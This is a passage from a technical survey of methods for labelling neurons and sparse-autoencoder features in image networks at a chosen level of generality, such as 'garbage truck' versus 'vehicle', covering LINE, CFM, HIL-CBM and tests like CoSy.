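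The best γ also depended on the candidate labels. It was 0.5 when they came from both sets of images, 0.4 when they came from the top images alone, and 0.1, the lowest value tested, when they were only the eight diagnoses. A value tuned on everyday photographs may therefore be too high for medical images. Bouanani and colleagues suggest calibrating γ on separate data but leave this to future work.

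One unit's top images all contained hair. Without contrast, every method labelled it "hair shafts present". With contrastive candidates, CSP and SemanticLens chose the narrower label "dense scalp hairs". For another unit, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken and also applied to the contrastive images. CSP instead chose "longitudinal nail streaks", which names a feature of the body rather than a narrower kind of close-up. No dermatologists rated the labels, and Bouanani and colleagues say experts would need to judge their practical use.

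### Whether gamma controls the level

Raising γ favours labels that distinguish the top-activating images from the contrastive ones. The new label may be narrower than the old one, but it can also be unrelated or broader.

For a ResNet-50 neuron, SemanticLens chose "resort area", while CSP chose "thatch palm", a kind of tree often found at resorts. "Thatch palm" is a more specific version of "palm", which Linear Explanations chose, but not of "resort area". For a ResNet-101 neuron that responds to scenery with several trees, CSP with γ at 1 first chose "cedar of Lebanon". With the contrastive candidates added to the list, it chose the much broader "natural forest setting", and the response to generated pictures rose from 7% to 25% of the maximum. γ stayed at 1, so the label became broader only because the list changed.

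Some levels may also be unreachable. In the formula for one pair, a label's score falls in a straight line as γ rises, and it falls faster the more the label resembles the contrastive image. A label in the middle of a taxonomy can stay below one of its neighbours at every value, as in this invented example:

| Label | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
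| Truck | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Garbage truck | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The top-scoring label changes from "vehicle" to "garbage truck" at a γ of about 0.38, and "truck" never scores highest. A user who wanted "truck" would have to remove the other two labels from the list. The same γ could produce a different level of specificity in another network with different contrastive images.

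The choice of contrastive images affects how specific the label is as much as γ does. If a neuron responds only to garbage trucks, other trucks can serve as contrastive images, and subtracting the features they share with garbage trucks pushes the label towards "garbage truck". If the neuron responds to all trucks, they activate it above its average, so CSP has to use other images, such as buses. Subtracting the features that trucks share with buses should then favour "truck" over "vehicle". The neuron's own responses therefore influence how specific the label is more than the user's preference does.

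A user could choose the contrastive images by hand, for example contrasting garbage trucks with other trucks to get a narrower label, or with cars to get a broader one. Bouanani and colleagues always selected the images automatically, so they didn't test this. The user would have to check that the chosen images activate the neuron only weakly. Otherwise, CSP could produce "garbage truck" for a neuron that responds equally to every truck.

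## Making a label more general with a language model

A method can make a label broader by giving a language model several narrow descriptions and asking it to name what they share. Describe-and-Dissect gives it image captions, and LINE, the 2026 method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, gives it concepts whose effect on the neuron LINE has already measured. Subtracting contrastive images usually makes a label narrower instead.

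### How LINE works

1. The software runs 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and averages the neuron's activation for each class. The five classes with the highest averages and five random ones form the starting scoreboard.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of one to three words. It also receives a list of its earlier proposals, which it may not repeat.
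3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of the concept, with the camera angle and lighting chosen at random.
4. The neuron's mean activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard. To keep the board at ten entries, the software drops the lowest one if the new concept beats it. Otherwise it drops an entry at random, and low scorers are the most likely to go.
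5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model sees the top three concepts and proposes a summary of them. The software draws and scores the summary like any other concept.
6. LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

The prompt for the ordinary rounds already encourages broader concepts, with the instruction that each proposal "must generalize, unify, or creatively combine relevant concepts". In one of its worked examples, the high scorers are a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian, and the sample answer is "polka dots". That label names a pattern all four share, whereas moving up WordNet from "dalmatian" would lead to "dog".

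Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the summary step as a way to find higher-order concepts, but their prompt also favours specific labels. They instruct the model to name what the top concepts have and the lower-scoring ones lack, and to prefer a label that is "specific and falsifiable over one that is broad or vague". In one example, the model answer for banana, lemon and pineapple is "yellow fruit". A user who wants "fruit" instead has to rewrite these instructions.

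### Neuron 1255

The neuron that ended up with the label "weightlifting" belongs to a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. Its starting scoreboard had "pool table" at the top with 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). At the bottom was "chocolate sauce" (0.06). The rounds then went as follows:

| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
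| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In the third round, the language model's output linked pool tables, dumbbells and barbells to exercise equipment on a flat surface. It had already used "flat surface", so it focused on the dumbbells and barbells and proposed "weightlifting", which scored far above everything else. The later rounds added little. Three of the ten proposals repeated concepts from the starting scoreboard, and most of the others named objects or materials used in weightlifting. The proposals never included "exercise", "sport" or "gym", the obvious wider categories.

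For the summary, the language model received "weightlifting", "pool table" and "dumbbell". Its explanation was that weightlifting and pool both involve physical activity with a table, while "dumbbell" scored low and lacked this feature. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that the resulting label, "table-based exercise", captures the broader concept behind the neuron even though it scored lower than "weightlifting".

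That reading is generous, since most weightlifting involves no table and "table-based exercise" therefore doesn't include it in the way that "vehicle" includes trucks. The summary also leaves out dumbbells, which scored higher than it did. The prompt probably caused this by asking the model to find something that the lower scorers lacked while showing it only the top three concepts, so the third-best concept had to serve as the poor match. Showing the model some concepts that barely activated the neuron, such as "chocolate sauce" from the starting scoreboard, would probably give it a better contrast.

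### The broader label stays on the scoreboard

LINE returns only the highest-scoring concept, and because the score is an average, it favours narrow labels. The software therefore usually finds and scores a broader label but returns a different one. In a test with 20 rounds instead of ten, the summary step supplied about 4% of the final labels. For the other neurons, a user who wants the summary label has to look it up in the scoreboard.

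To get a more general label from LINE, the user has to change both the prompt and the rule for choosing a label. A prompt that required wider categories would put more of them on the scoreboard, but LINE would still return the label with the highest mean activation. A new rule could instead choose the broadest label that scores at least 90% as much as the best one.

The scoreboards that Zaigrajew and colleagues published show what such a rule would do. The last column gives the summary's score as a share of the winner's.

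| Label returned | Score | Summary | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan | 2.91 | Bird | 2.80 | 96% |
| Bathroom fixture | 6.27 | Sanitation | 4.84 | 77% |
| Barber chair | 5.26 | Furniture | 3.36 | 64% |
| Weightlifting | 1.46 | Table-based exercise | 0.66 | 45% |
| American coot | 3.22 | Bird | 0.95 | 30% |
| Peacock | 3.32 | Iridescence | 0.88 | 27% |
| Bouvier des Flandres | 2.25 | Dog breed | 0.17 | 8% |

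"Bird" appears twice, with very different results. LINE uses fixed random seeds, so it should draw the same five birds each time, and the difference should come from the neurons. One neuron responds to those birds almost as strongly as to ptarmigans, so "bird" is a reasonable label for it. The other hardly responds to them, although it responds to coots, which are water birds. Its second-best concept, "waterfowl", scored 2.89. At 89.8%, that falls just short of the 90% rule, but most users would accept it. Moving up another level to "bird" loses most of the activation.

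The summary in the last row went wrong for another reason. The neuron seems to respond to two unrelated things. The Bouvier des Flandres is a large, shaggy dog, but the neuron's second-best concept was "organ", with 2.16. The language model summarised only the dogs, and typical pictures of dog breeds hardly activated the neuron. No broader label would help. It is safer to check the second and third entries before accepting any summary, and to list them separately if they have nothing in common.

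Sometimes the winning label is already fairly broad. For a neuron in a scene-recognition network, LINE ranked "marsh bird species" (2.27) above "dowitcher" (2.24), an ImageNet class for one kind of marsh bird. The summary, "marsh bird", scored 2.22. The three scores are so close that the order could easily change with different pictures, and the user can choose among the labels by how general they are.

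Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend that auditors report full scoreboards, because a single label can give false confidence about a neuron with complex behaviour. The scoreboard is also more useful for choosing how general a label should be.

### Results

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on six networks: two versions each of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers. As before, AUC compares generated pictures of the label with ordinary photographs, and the correlation is between activations and how well each photograph matches the label, as rated by SigLIP, a vision-language model. The published tables multiply correlations by ten, so their 0.47 means 0.047. The table below gives the unmultiplied values.

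| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting classes only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The second row shows LINE without the language model, where it returns the best class from the starting scoreboard. This version beats the three older methods on both measures, and about half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect on AUC comes from how it picks a class. The ten rounds and the summary add the rest, although they produced the winning label for only 25% of neurons on average. In the 20-round test, scores improved quickly over the first five rounds, more slowly until about the fifteenth, and little after that.

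All the correlations are close to zero. A correlation of 0.047 means the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the neuron's activations. LINE beats Describe-and-Dissect by 0.006 on this measure, while the scores of individual neurons vary by about 0.05. On three of the six networks, the version without the language model had a higher correlation than LINE itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that their score resembles AUC, which is only weakly related to the correlation, and suggest that a different score might give more useful labels.

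In an appendix, Zaigrajew and colleagues joined each neuron's top three concepts with the word "AND" and tested the whole phrase as a label. AUC barely changed (0.96), but the correlation rose by half, to 0.072. The image generator and SigLIP process the phrase as ordinary text, so "AND" doesn't narrow it as it would in an INVERT formula. The improvement suggests that a single LINE label leaves out part of what many neurons respond to. Zaigrajew and colleagues decided against making these phrases the standard output because they can be complicated or consist of synonyms, but three concepts are still a better starting point for a broader label than one.

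### How far to trust the scores

LINE and the benchmark that produced the AUC scores both generate images with Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE might find labels that suit that generator's style rather than the neuron. To check this, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with FLUX.1 instead and left the benchmark unchanged. AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84. The correlation, which involves no generated images, hardly changed (0.046).

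This answers the objection about the generator, but LINE still chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures of them activate the neuron, and the benchmark scores labels by the same criterion. LINE's advantage is small on the correlation, which doesn't share this bias.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested the labels on real photographs, using an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from scenes that activated the neuron. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding neuron's activation fell to nearly zero. The editing sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other parts of the picture, so someone had to inspect the results. The test supports the labels but can't show how specific they should be. Removing a garbage truck from a street also removes a truck and a vehicle, so the activation would fall whichever of the three labels was right.

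The score is an average over five pictures, so a single outlier can distort it. Bai and colleagues rejected simple averages for Describe-and-Dissect for this reason. If four pictures activate a neuron at 1 and the fifth at 6, the average is 2, the same as for five pictures at 2 each. Outliers are probably a bigger problem for broad concepts, because pictures of "furniture" differ more from one another than pictures of barber chairs do. The generator may also keep drawing the same typical example of a broad concept. If every picture of "furniture" shows a sofa, the score is little evidence of how the neuron responds to chairs or tables. Naming the members of the category and scoring each one separately would test a broad label more fairly.

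Some concepts are hard to draw. For "weighted axis", the generator had no clear object to show, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found that with such abstract concepts the lighting and camera angle often overshadowed the concept. Another neuron responded to French horns (2.66) and safety pins (2.57), but the summary "curved shape" scored only 0.28. The neuron may not respond to curved shapes in general, or the pictures may not have shown the right kind of curve. The user can't tell which from the score alone, but LINE saves the pictures, so the user can look at them before rejecting a broad label.

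This problem is worse in specialised fields. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that language models and image generators may not know the concepts in medical and satellite images well enough. The ImageNet starting classes would also be a poor guide there. On ordinary images, the starting list had a limited effect. When the team kept a random tenth of the classes, AUC fell by at most 0.06, and the language model wrote up to 58% of the winning labels.

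LINE is also slow. It took six to nine minutes per neuron on data-centre graphics cards, and 88% of the time went on generating images. Labelling all 2,048 neurons in the last layer of the scene-recognition ResNet-50 would take nearly ten days on one card at the speed measured for that model. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest using fewer rounds or a smaller image generator to save time.

Someone who already knows how general they want the labels to be could use a faster method, which the team didn't test. They could write a list of concepts at that level, generate pictures of them once and run the pictures through the network for every neuron. That last step takes less than 1% of LINE's time. They would then need the language model only for neurons that match nothing on the list.

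### Asking an agent for a level

LINE follows the same loop for every neuron, whereas an interpretability agent lets a model plan its own experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, which gives a vision-language model tools for finding a neuron's top-activating images, generating new images, editing existing ones and summarising results. The model writes code to call these tools and uses the results to choose its next experiment. OpenMAIA (2025) is a similar agent based on open-source models.

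*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a later, more flexible agent whose interface is based on MAIA's. SAIA can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse results from earlier ones. It also has a tool that describes the image regions where a neuron is active.

An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so a user could ask it for the broadest category whose members nearly all activate the neuron, and its tools are enough to carry out that request. For a neuron that responds to garbage trucks, the agent could generate pictures of pickups, fire engines, buses and cars and measure the activation for each. It could also edit a garbage truck into a bus while keeping the street the same. If every truck activates the neuron and the buses and cars don't, the answer is "truck". LINE never runs this kind of systematic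 comparison, because its language model proposes one concept at a time, each meant to raise the score.

The existing prompts don't include a request for a more general label. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts, including sparse autoencoder features. Its prompt specifies a description consisting of a "specific visual concept" followed by a "short label". This wording already favours a narrow label, so a user who wants a broad one would have to change it.

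It is unclear whether asking an agent for a more general or more specific label works, as there seems to be no published experiment in which an agent labelled the same neurons at different requested levels. The agent might change only its wording. Asked for a broad label, it might write "vehicle" for a neuron that responds only to trucks, and the request would appear to have worked. The request should therefore also require the agent to report the neuron's activations for neighbouring categories, so that the user can see whether they support the broader word.

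Zaigrajew and colleagues say that agents such as MAIA and OpenMAIA are complex and hard to interpret, and they present LINE as a simpler and more controllable alternative. They didn't include either agent in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy the simpler design gains or loses. Their point about transparency is somewhat persuasive, since LINE records a score for every concept it tries in the same way for every neuron. An agent may run different experiments on each neuron, which makes it harder to keep labels equally general across a layer.

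## Labelling features that are arranged from general to specific

The methods so far adjust the label of an existing neuron. Other methods find new features at several levels of generality, label each one, and let the user move between broad and narrow ones. Most work of this kind uses sparse autoencoders. If one feature responds to all vehicles and another only to trucks, each can have an accurate label.

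### How nesting separates broad features from narrow ones

A standard sparse autoencoder takes an embedding and calculates an activation for each of several thousand features. It sets most of these activations to zero, multiplies each remaining feature's vector by its activation, and adds up the results. Training brings this sum as close as possible to the original embedding. This procedure doesn't require any feature to be broad, so an autoencoder with enough features could have one each for garbage trucks, pickups and buses, but none for vehicles in general.

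"Matryoshka" autoencoders, named after Russian dolls, change what training rewards. In the version with nested dictionaries, the features have a fixed order and fall into groups. The software rebuilds each embedding from the first group alone, then from the first two groups, and so on, and adds up the errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + …

Here x is the embedding, x̂₁ is the version rebuilt from the first group, and x̂₂ is the version rebuilt from the first two groups. The first group is small but has to rebuild every embedding as well as it can, which favours features useful for many images.

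Suppose three embeddings consist of these parts, all at right angles to one another:

- garbage truck: 3 vehicle + 2 truck + 1 hopper
- pickup: 3 vehicle + 2 truck + 1 open bed
- bus: 3 vehicle + 2 passenger cabin

If the first group has room for one feature, a "vehicle" feature leaves a total squared error of 14 (5 + 5 + 4). A feature that reconstructs garbage trucks perfectly but is inactive for the others leaves 27. Training therefore favours "vehicle". A "truck" feature in the next group then reduces the error from 14 to 6. Its vector contains only what trucks add to vehicles in general, so the software has trouble labelling it.

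An early feature is broad only in that it helps with many training images. If half the images showed dogs, a feature for dogs could come before one for vehicles.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different kind of nesting. Their training code rebuilds each embedding from its few strongest features, then from larger sets that grow in powers of two. A feature's rank by strength can change from image to image, so its position in the dictionary doesn't show how broad it is. The team validated over 120 concepts, which is few compared with the 4,096 features in even their smallest autoencoder.

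### Comparison with a biological taxonomy

Species have an agreed taxonomy, so they can be used to test whether the groups of features run from broad to narrow. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained a nested autoencoder on embeddings of wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist dataset. They chose group sizes to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset.

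A feature's depth is the average level of the lowest taxonomic group shared by each pair of its 16 top-activating images. For example, two birds from different orders share a class, which counts as level 3.

| Features in the group | Matching level | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kingdom (1) | 3.33 |
| 16 | Phylum (2) | 2.92 |
| 69 | Class (3) | 3.85 |
| 359 | Order (4) | 3.86 |
| 1,536 | Family (5) | 4.06 |

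Pach and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's hierarchy can align with the human one, but the trend towards more specific features in later groups is weak. The first and last groups differ by less than one level of the taxonomy, and the second group is broader than the first. The three features meant to match kingdoms were, on average, closer to classes, although an average of three features is unreliable.

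The test may also make broad features look narrow, because it uses only their top-activating images. A user should therefore not assume that a feature from an early group deserves a broad label.

### Finding parents and children

CFM, called Insight in an earlier version, looks for explicit links between features instead of relying on their order. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, describe the procedure:

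1. CLIP divides each image into 196 patches and produces an embedding for each. A small extra layer smooths these by blending patches that DINO, another vision model, represents similarly.
2. A nested autoencoder with 8,192 features processes each patch, with about 12 features active at a time. The features form six groups, which grow from about 65 features to about 4,450.
3. For every pair of features, the software measures how reliably one is active where the other is. If the result is at least 0.75, the first feature becomes a parent of the second.
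4. The software labels each feature, using its parents' vectors as well as its own.

The measure in the third step is a weighted conditional probability:

C = (child's total activation on patches where the parent is also active) ÷ (child's total activation on all patches)

Suppose a "sailboat" feature has activations of 5, 4, 1 and 1 on four patches, and a "boat" feature is also active on the first two. C is then (5 + 4)/(5 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.82, so "boat" becomes a parent of "sailboat". The two patches without "boat" count for less because "sailboat" is only weakly active there. "Sailboat" should not become a parent of "boat", because many boats have no sails.

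Comparing patches rather than whole images avoids some false links. Cows often stand in fields, so comparing whole images might make "field" a parent of "cow", but the two usually occupy different patches. Wittenmayer and colleagues inspected the hierarchies and chose a threshold of 0.75, the lowest value that avoided spurious children. Raising it would remove weaker links, but it wouldn't control how general or specific the labels are.

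### Using parents to correct labels

The simplest way to label a feature is to find the text whose CLIP embedding is closest to the feature's vector. This works well for the first group. In later groups, the vector contains only what the feature adds to its parents, as with "truck" in the invented example, so the closest text can be unrelated to the feature.

One feature that responded to baked potatoes got the label "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Its parent feature was labelled "Potatoes". CFM weights the parent's vector by C and by how active the parent is on the child's top patches, then adds it to the child's vector. It also adds a constant vector that the autoencoder uses for every patch. The closest text to the sum was "Baked Potato".

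The parent's vector corrects what the label is about, and the child's own vector keeps it specific. However, several descendants of a "sun lounger" feature got labels that were too general, even though the links between the features made sense. Wittenmayer and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary lacked the right words or that CLIP matched those words poorly to the images. Adding the parent's vector could also have contributed, since it pulls every child's label towards the parent's. Relabelling a few of these features with less weight on the parent's vector would show whether it did.

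### Following the "motor car" family

The feature "motor car" has many more specific features beneath it. One is "military vehicle", which also has "military service" as a parent. "Alloy wheels" is further down, and "rim" is at a still finer level.

Someone who finds the label "military vehicle" too narrow could move up to "motor car", which is close to a broader category. Moving up to "military service" would instead give an activity that the vehicle is used for. Moving up from "rim" leads to larger objects rather than broader categories. A rim isn't a kind of car, so "motor car" would be a poor label for a feature that responds only to rims. "Car part" would be a suitable broader label.

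Parts appear in the hierarchy because of the rule for finding parents. A patch that shows a wheel also shows part of a car, so both features are active there. Wittenmayer and colleagues deliberately include parts as well as kinds, and their other families contain other relationships. "Electricity" has descendants such as "solar panel" and "charging", which look nothing like the top images for "electricity". Some links under "vintage lace" connect a material to things made of it.

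Before replacing a feature's label with its parent's, the user should check whether every example of the child is also an example of the parent. For example, "boat" can replace "sailboat" because every sailboat is a boat, but "electricity" can't replace "solar panel" because a solar panel isn't a kind of electricity.

### How reliable are the links and labels?

Wittenmayer and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with five raters for each question. The raters saw the top images and active regions for 1,000 features and judged more than half mostly or completely consistent. They also rated most of the parent-child pairs they saw as "mostly" or "fully" related. But this rating can't show that the parent is a broader category, because a wheel and a car are also closely related.

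A separate test used GPT-5.5 to judge the direction of the links in 1,000 linked pairs. GPT-5.5 identified a recognisable concept in both features for 727 pairs, and a clear parent-child direction in 376 of those. Its direction matched CFM's in 300 of the 376, which gives the published accuracy of 79.79%. Those 300 pairs are only 30% of all the pairs tested.

The other 624 pairs aren't necessarily wrong, because the judge had only five images per feature and could answer that the relation was unclear. But its instructions counted a tail as a child of a dog, so some of the 300 confirmed links probably join parts to wholes. The share of links useful for choosing a broader label could therefore be well below 30%.

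GPT-5 mini checked the labels by judging whether the ten leading concepts for each photograph were present. CFM's labels were correct 42.8 percentage points more often than labels drawn at random from its set. The lead over random labels was 26.2 points for the autoencoder of Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek and 20.4 points for an older method, DN-CBM. The methods use different features and vocabularies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adding parents.

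Other benchmarks test whether the features preserve what CLIP represents and whether they correspond to definite regions.

| Test | CFM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with annotated regions (IoU × 100, COCO-Stuff) | 44.5 | 20.0, the better of two autoencoders trained on whole images |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.9% | 80.2%, a classifier trained directly on CLIP |
| Accuracy on scenes (Places365) | 55.4% | 55.1%, the same kind of classifier |
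| Segmentation, average IoU × 100 | 41.3 | 41.4, the same smoothed CLIP model without the autoencoder |

CFM loses little accuracy, but these tests don't measure whether its features' labels are at the right level of specificity.

### Parents that switch off

A parent feature may be inactive on the images where its child is most active, a problem called absorption. For example, a "tennis" feature might respond to courts and players but not to rackets, because the "tennis racket" feature responds to those images instead. The label "tennis" would then be misleading, because the feature leaves out rackets.

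*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures for such problems. One is the share of a child's images on which the parent is also active, which is close to CFM's C without the weighting. Another is whether a parent's activation rises with its children's. If it falls as theirs rises, the children are gradually absorbing it. A third is whether a child's images resemble one another more than the parent's do, as they should if the child is narrower.

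Grandien and colleagues applied these measures to current autoencoders trained on images. They found that the features provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that both sudden and gradual absorption systematically reduced the quality of those hierarchies. Absorption can also remove links under CFM's rule. If "tennis" switches off for most rackets, C falls below 0.75 and the link disappears, so a user looking for a broader label than "tennis racket" won't find "tennis" above it.

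One solution is to build the dependence into the autoencoder. In the model that *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes, each top-level feature has its own small dictionary of sub-features, which contribute only when their parent feature is active. The design doesn't guarantee that the parent is a broader category, though. Each sub-feature also has only one parent, so "military vehicle" couldn't sit under both "motor car" and "military service".

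### Building the levels into a classifier

Researchers label an autoencoder's features after it has learned them, whereas the developers of a concept bottleneck model choose the concepts first. They then train a neuron for each concept and have the classifier predict from those neurons alone. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to two levels in a model called HIL-CBM.

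GPT-4 first groups the classes into broader categories, unless the dataset already has them. It then lists visual features for recognising each class and each category. Training creates two layers of neurons, a general one for the category features and a specific one for the class features, and adjusts each neuron to match CLIP's scores for its feature. One classifier uses the general layer to predict "dog", for example, and another uses the specific layer to predict "Tibetan mastiff". Additional training objectives encourage the two layers to focus on the same part of the image and the two predictions to agree.

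The results below are for ResNet-based models.

| Dataset | Specific classes | General categories | Accuracy, specific | Accuracy, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 20 | 69.50% | 73.55% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 70 | 75.35% | 83.08% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 9 | 47.59% | 57.91% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61 | 75.54% | 81.50% |

On ImageNet's specific classes, HIL-CBM was slightly more accurate than SALF-CBM (75.32%) and much more accurate than LF-CBM (71.95%), both earlier models with a single level. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hierarchy, because giving LF-CBM as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy only to 72.09%. But HIL-CBM reached just 72.03% without the two consistency objectives that tie its levels together during training, so having two levels did not improve accuracy on ImageNet without them.

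The general layer is useful mainly for its explanations, because its classifier predicts categories less accurately than the specific classifier does. Looking up the category of the specific prediction gives the right category for 87.77% of ImageNet images, compared with 81.50% for the classifier trained to predict categories directly. The two classifiers also disagreed on the category for about one image in six.

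Xie and colleagues asked 50 people to rate explanations for 35 ImageNet photographs from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM scored 3.39 for helping people understand the prediction, compared with 2.85 for LF-CBM. For how accurate the explanations seemed, HIL-CBM scored 3.38 and LF-CBM scored 2.84. HIL-CBM gave reasons at two levels while LF-CBM gave them at one, so the study can't separate the benefit of general concepts from that of a fuller explanation.

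HIL-CBM's developers directly control how general or specific its concepts are, but they have to choose the level before training. Xie and colleagues left out "animal" because it depends on properties that are hard to see, such as breathing, and "canine" because such intermediate terms can be unfamiliar or too similar to neighbouring terms. A user who later wants either level would have to retrain the model.

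### What this offers for existing neurons

CFM describes new features calculated from CLIP's output, and HIL-CBM trains new neurons, so neither relabels a neuron in an existing network. Someone who needs a broader label for a particular ResNet neuron still has to test that neuron's responses.

CFM's features could supply candidates for such a test. The user could run the same images through both models, find the feature whose active regions overlap most with the neuron's, and compare the neuron with that feature's parents and children. This would provide regions at several levels of generality without people having to outline them. CFM's errors would carry over, so the user would first need to discard links to parts and materials. The published tests of CFM don't cover this use.

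Grouping labels is simpler if the aim is to summarise many existing neurons. SemanticLens, for example, groups the neurons of a ResNet-50 under parent categories such as "dog". The neurons keep their narrow labels, and the user can open a category to see them. The categories can come from WordNet or a language model. For HIL-CBM, GPT-4 similarly sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 groups.

A group's name summarises its members' labels, but each neuron may respond to something narrower. For example, "truck" is a fair name for a group of three neurons labelled "garbage truck", "pickup" and "fire engine", even if none of them responds to trucks in general. In that case, relabelling each neuron "truck" would make all three labels too broad.

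## Checking a label at the chosen level

A label that is too narrow leaves out images that activate the neuron, while one that is too broad includes images that don't. Many common tests detect only one of these errors. The table applies several such tests to the invented truck neuron from the first section. It treats the neuron as either on or off and assumes that images generated from a label activate it as often as photographs that fit the label.

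| Test | Garbage truck | Truck | Vehicle | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the label's own images that activate the neuron | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | Too broad |
| AUC against random control images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | Too broad |
| Mean activation difference against the same controls | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | Too broad |
| Share of the activating images that the label covers | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Too narrow |
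| Share of images outside the label that activate the neuron (lower is better) | 8.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% | Too narrow |
| Correlation over all 1,000 images | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.47 | Both |
| F1 score over all 1,000 images | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 | Both |

### Generated pictures and random controls

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced the test that Zaigrajew and colleagues later used for LINE's AUC scores. It has three steps:

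1. An image generator draws pictures of the label.
2. The software runs these pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and records the neuron's activations.
3. It compares the two sets of activations using AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD).

MAD = (mean activation on the generated pictures − mean activation on the controls) ÷ standard deviation on the controls

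AUC depends only on how the images rank, while MAD also reflects how strongly the neuron responds. Kopf and colleagues tested both scores on output neurons in four ImageNet networks, because the correct labels for these neurons are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49, so CoSy can reject an unrelated label. But a random class is rarely a broader or narrower version of the correct one, so this experiment doesn't show whether CoSy can find the right level.

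In the truck example, the neuron activates on 90% of garbage truck pictures and 10% of random control images. If ties count as half, the AUC of "garbage truck" is 0.5 + (0.90 − 0.10)/2, or 0.90. The neuron also activates on 90% of pictures of trucks in general, so "truck" gets the same score. It activates on only 32% of vehicle pictures, which lowers the AUC of "vehicle" to 0.61.

CoSy therefore detects that "vehicle" is too broad but not that "garbage truck" is too narrow. The trucks that the narrow label leaves out appear only among the controls, where they count as ordinary photographs. Any test that uses only the label's own images and random controls has this limitation. If garbage trucks activated the neuron slightly more strongly than other trucks, CoSy would even give the narrower label a higher score.

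Labels that are hard for an image generator to draw can also score badly, as they did in LINE. MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "similar patterns", and its average AUC was only 0.44 to 0.65 across six networks. Kopf and colleagues think the generator's difficulty with such phrases probably contributed significantly to the low scores.

### Using generated pictures to discard labels

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, built a similar test into the labelling method itself:

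1. The software keeps only neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to most. In the main experiments, the activation at the 99th percentile had to be more than ten times the median.
2. It crops each neuron's top 20 images to the active regions and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks two candidate labels for each group.
3. An image generator draws pictures of each candidate. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing dataset does.
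4. The software discards candidates whose activation rate is below the average for all candidates.

For one ResNet-18 neuron, the candidate labels included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so the test rejected the first and kept the second.

On a ResNet-50, the labels that remained after verification had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Ji and colleagues describe this as about 1.5 times the rate of the best earlier method, but discarding labels with below-average scores automatically raises the average. A fairer comparison of the labels the two methods propose uses the rate without verification, which was 72.9%, or about 1.3 times CLIP-Dissect's.

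Like CoSy, the activation rate uses only pictures of the label, so it can't detect when a label is too narrow. For the truck neuron, "vehicle" would fail but "garbage truck" would pass. The strict threshold could make this worse. If garbage trucks produce the strongest activations, pictures of other trucks may fall below the top 1% even though they activate the neuron strongly. Ji and colleagues present labels such as "short dense coat" as an improvement on "dog", but their test can't show whether the narrower label leaves out other things that activate the neuron.

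### Error margins

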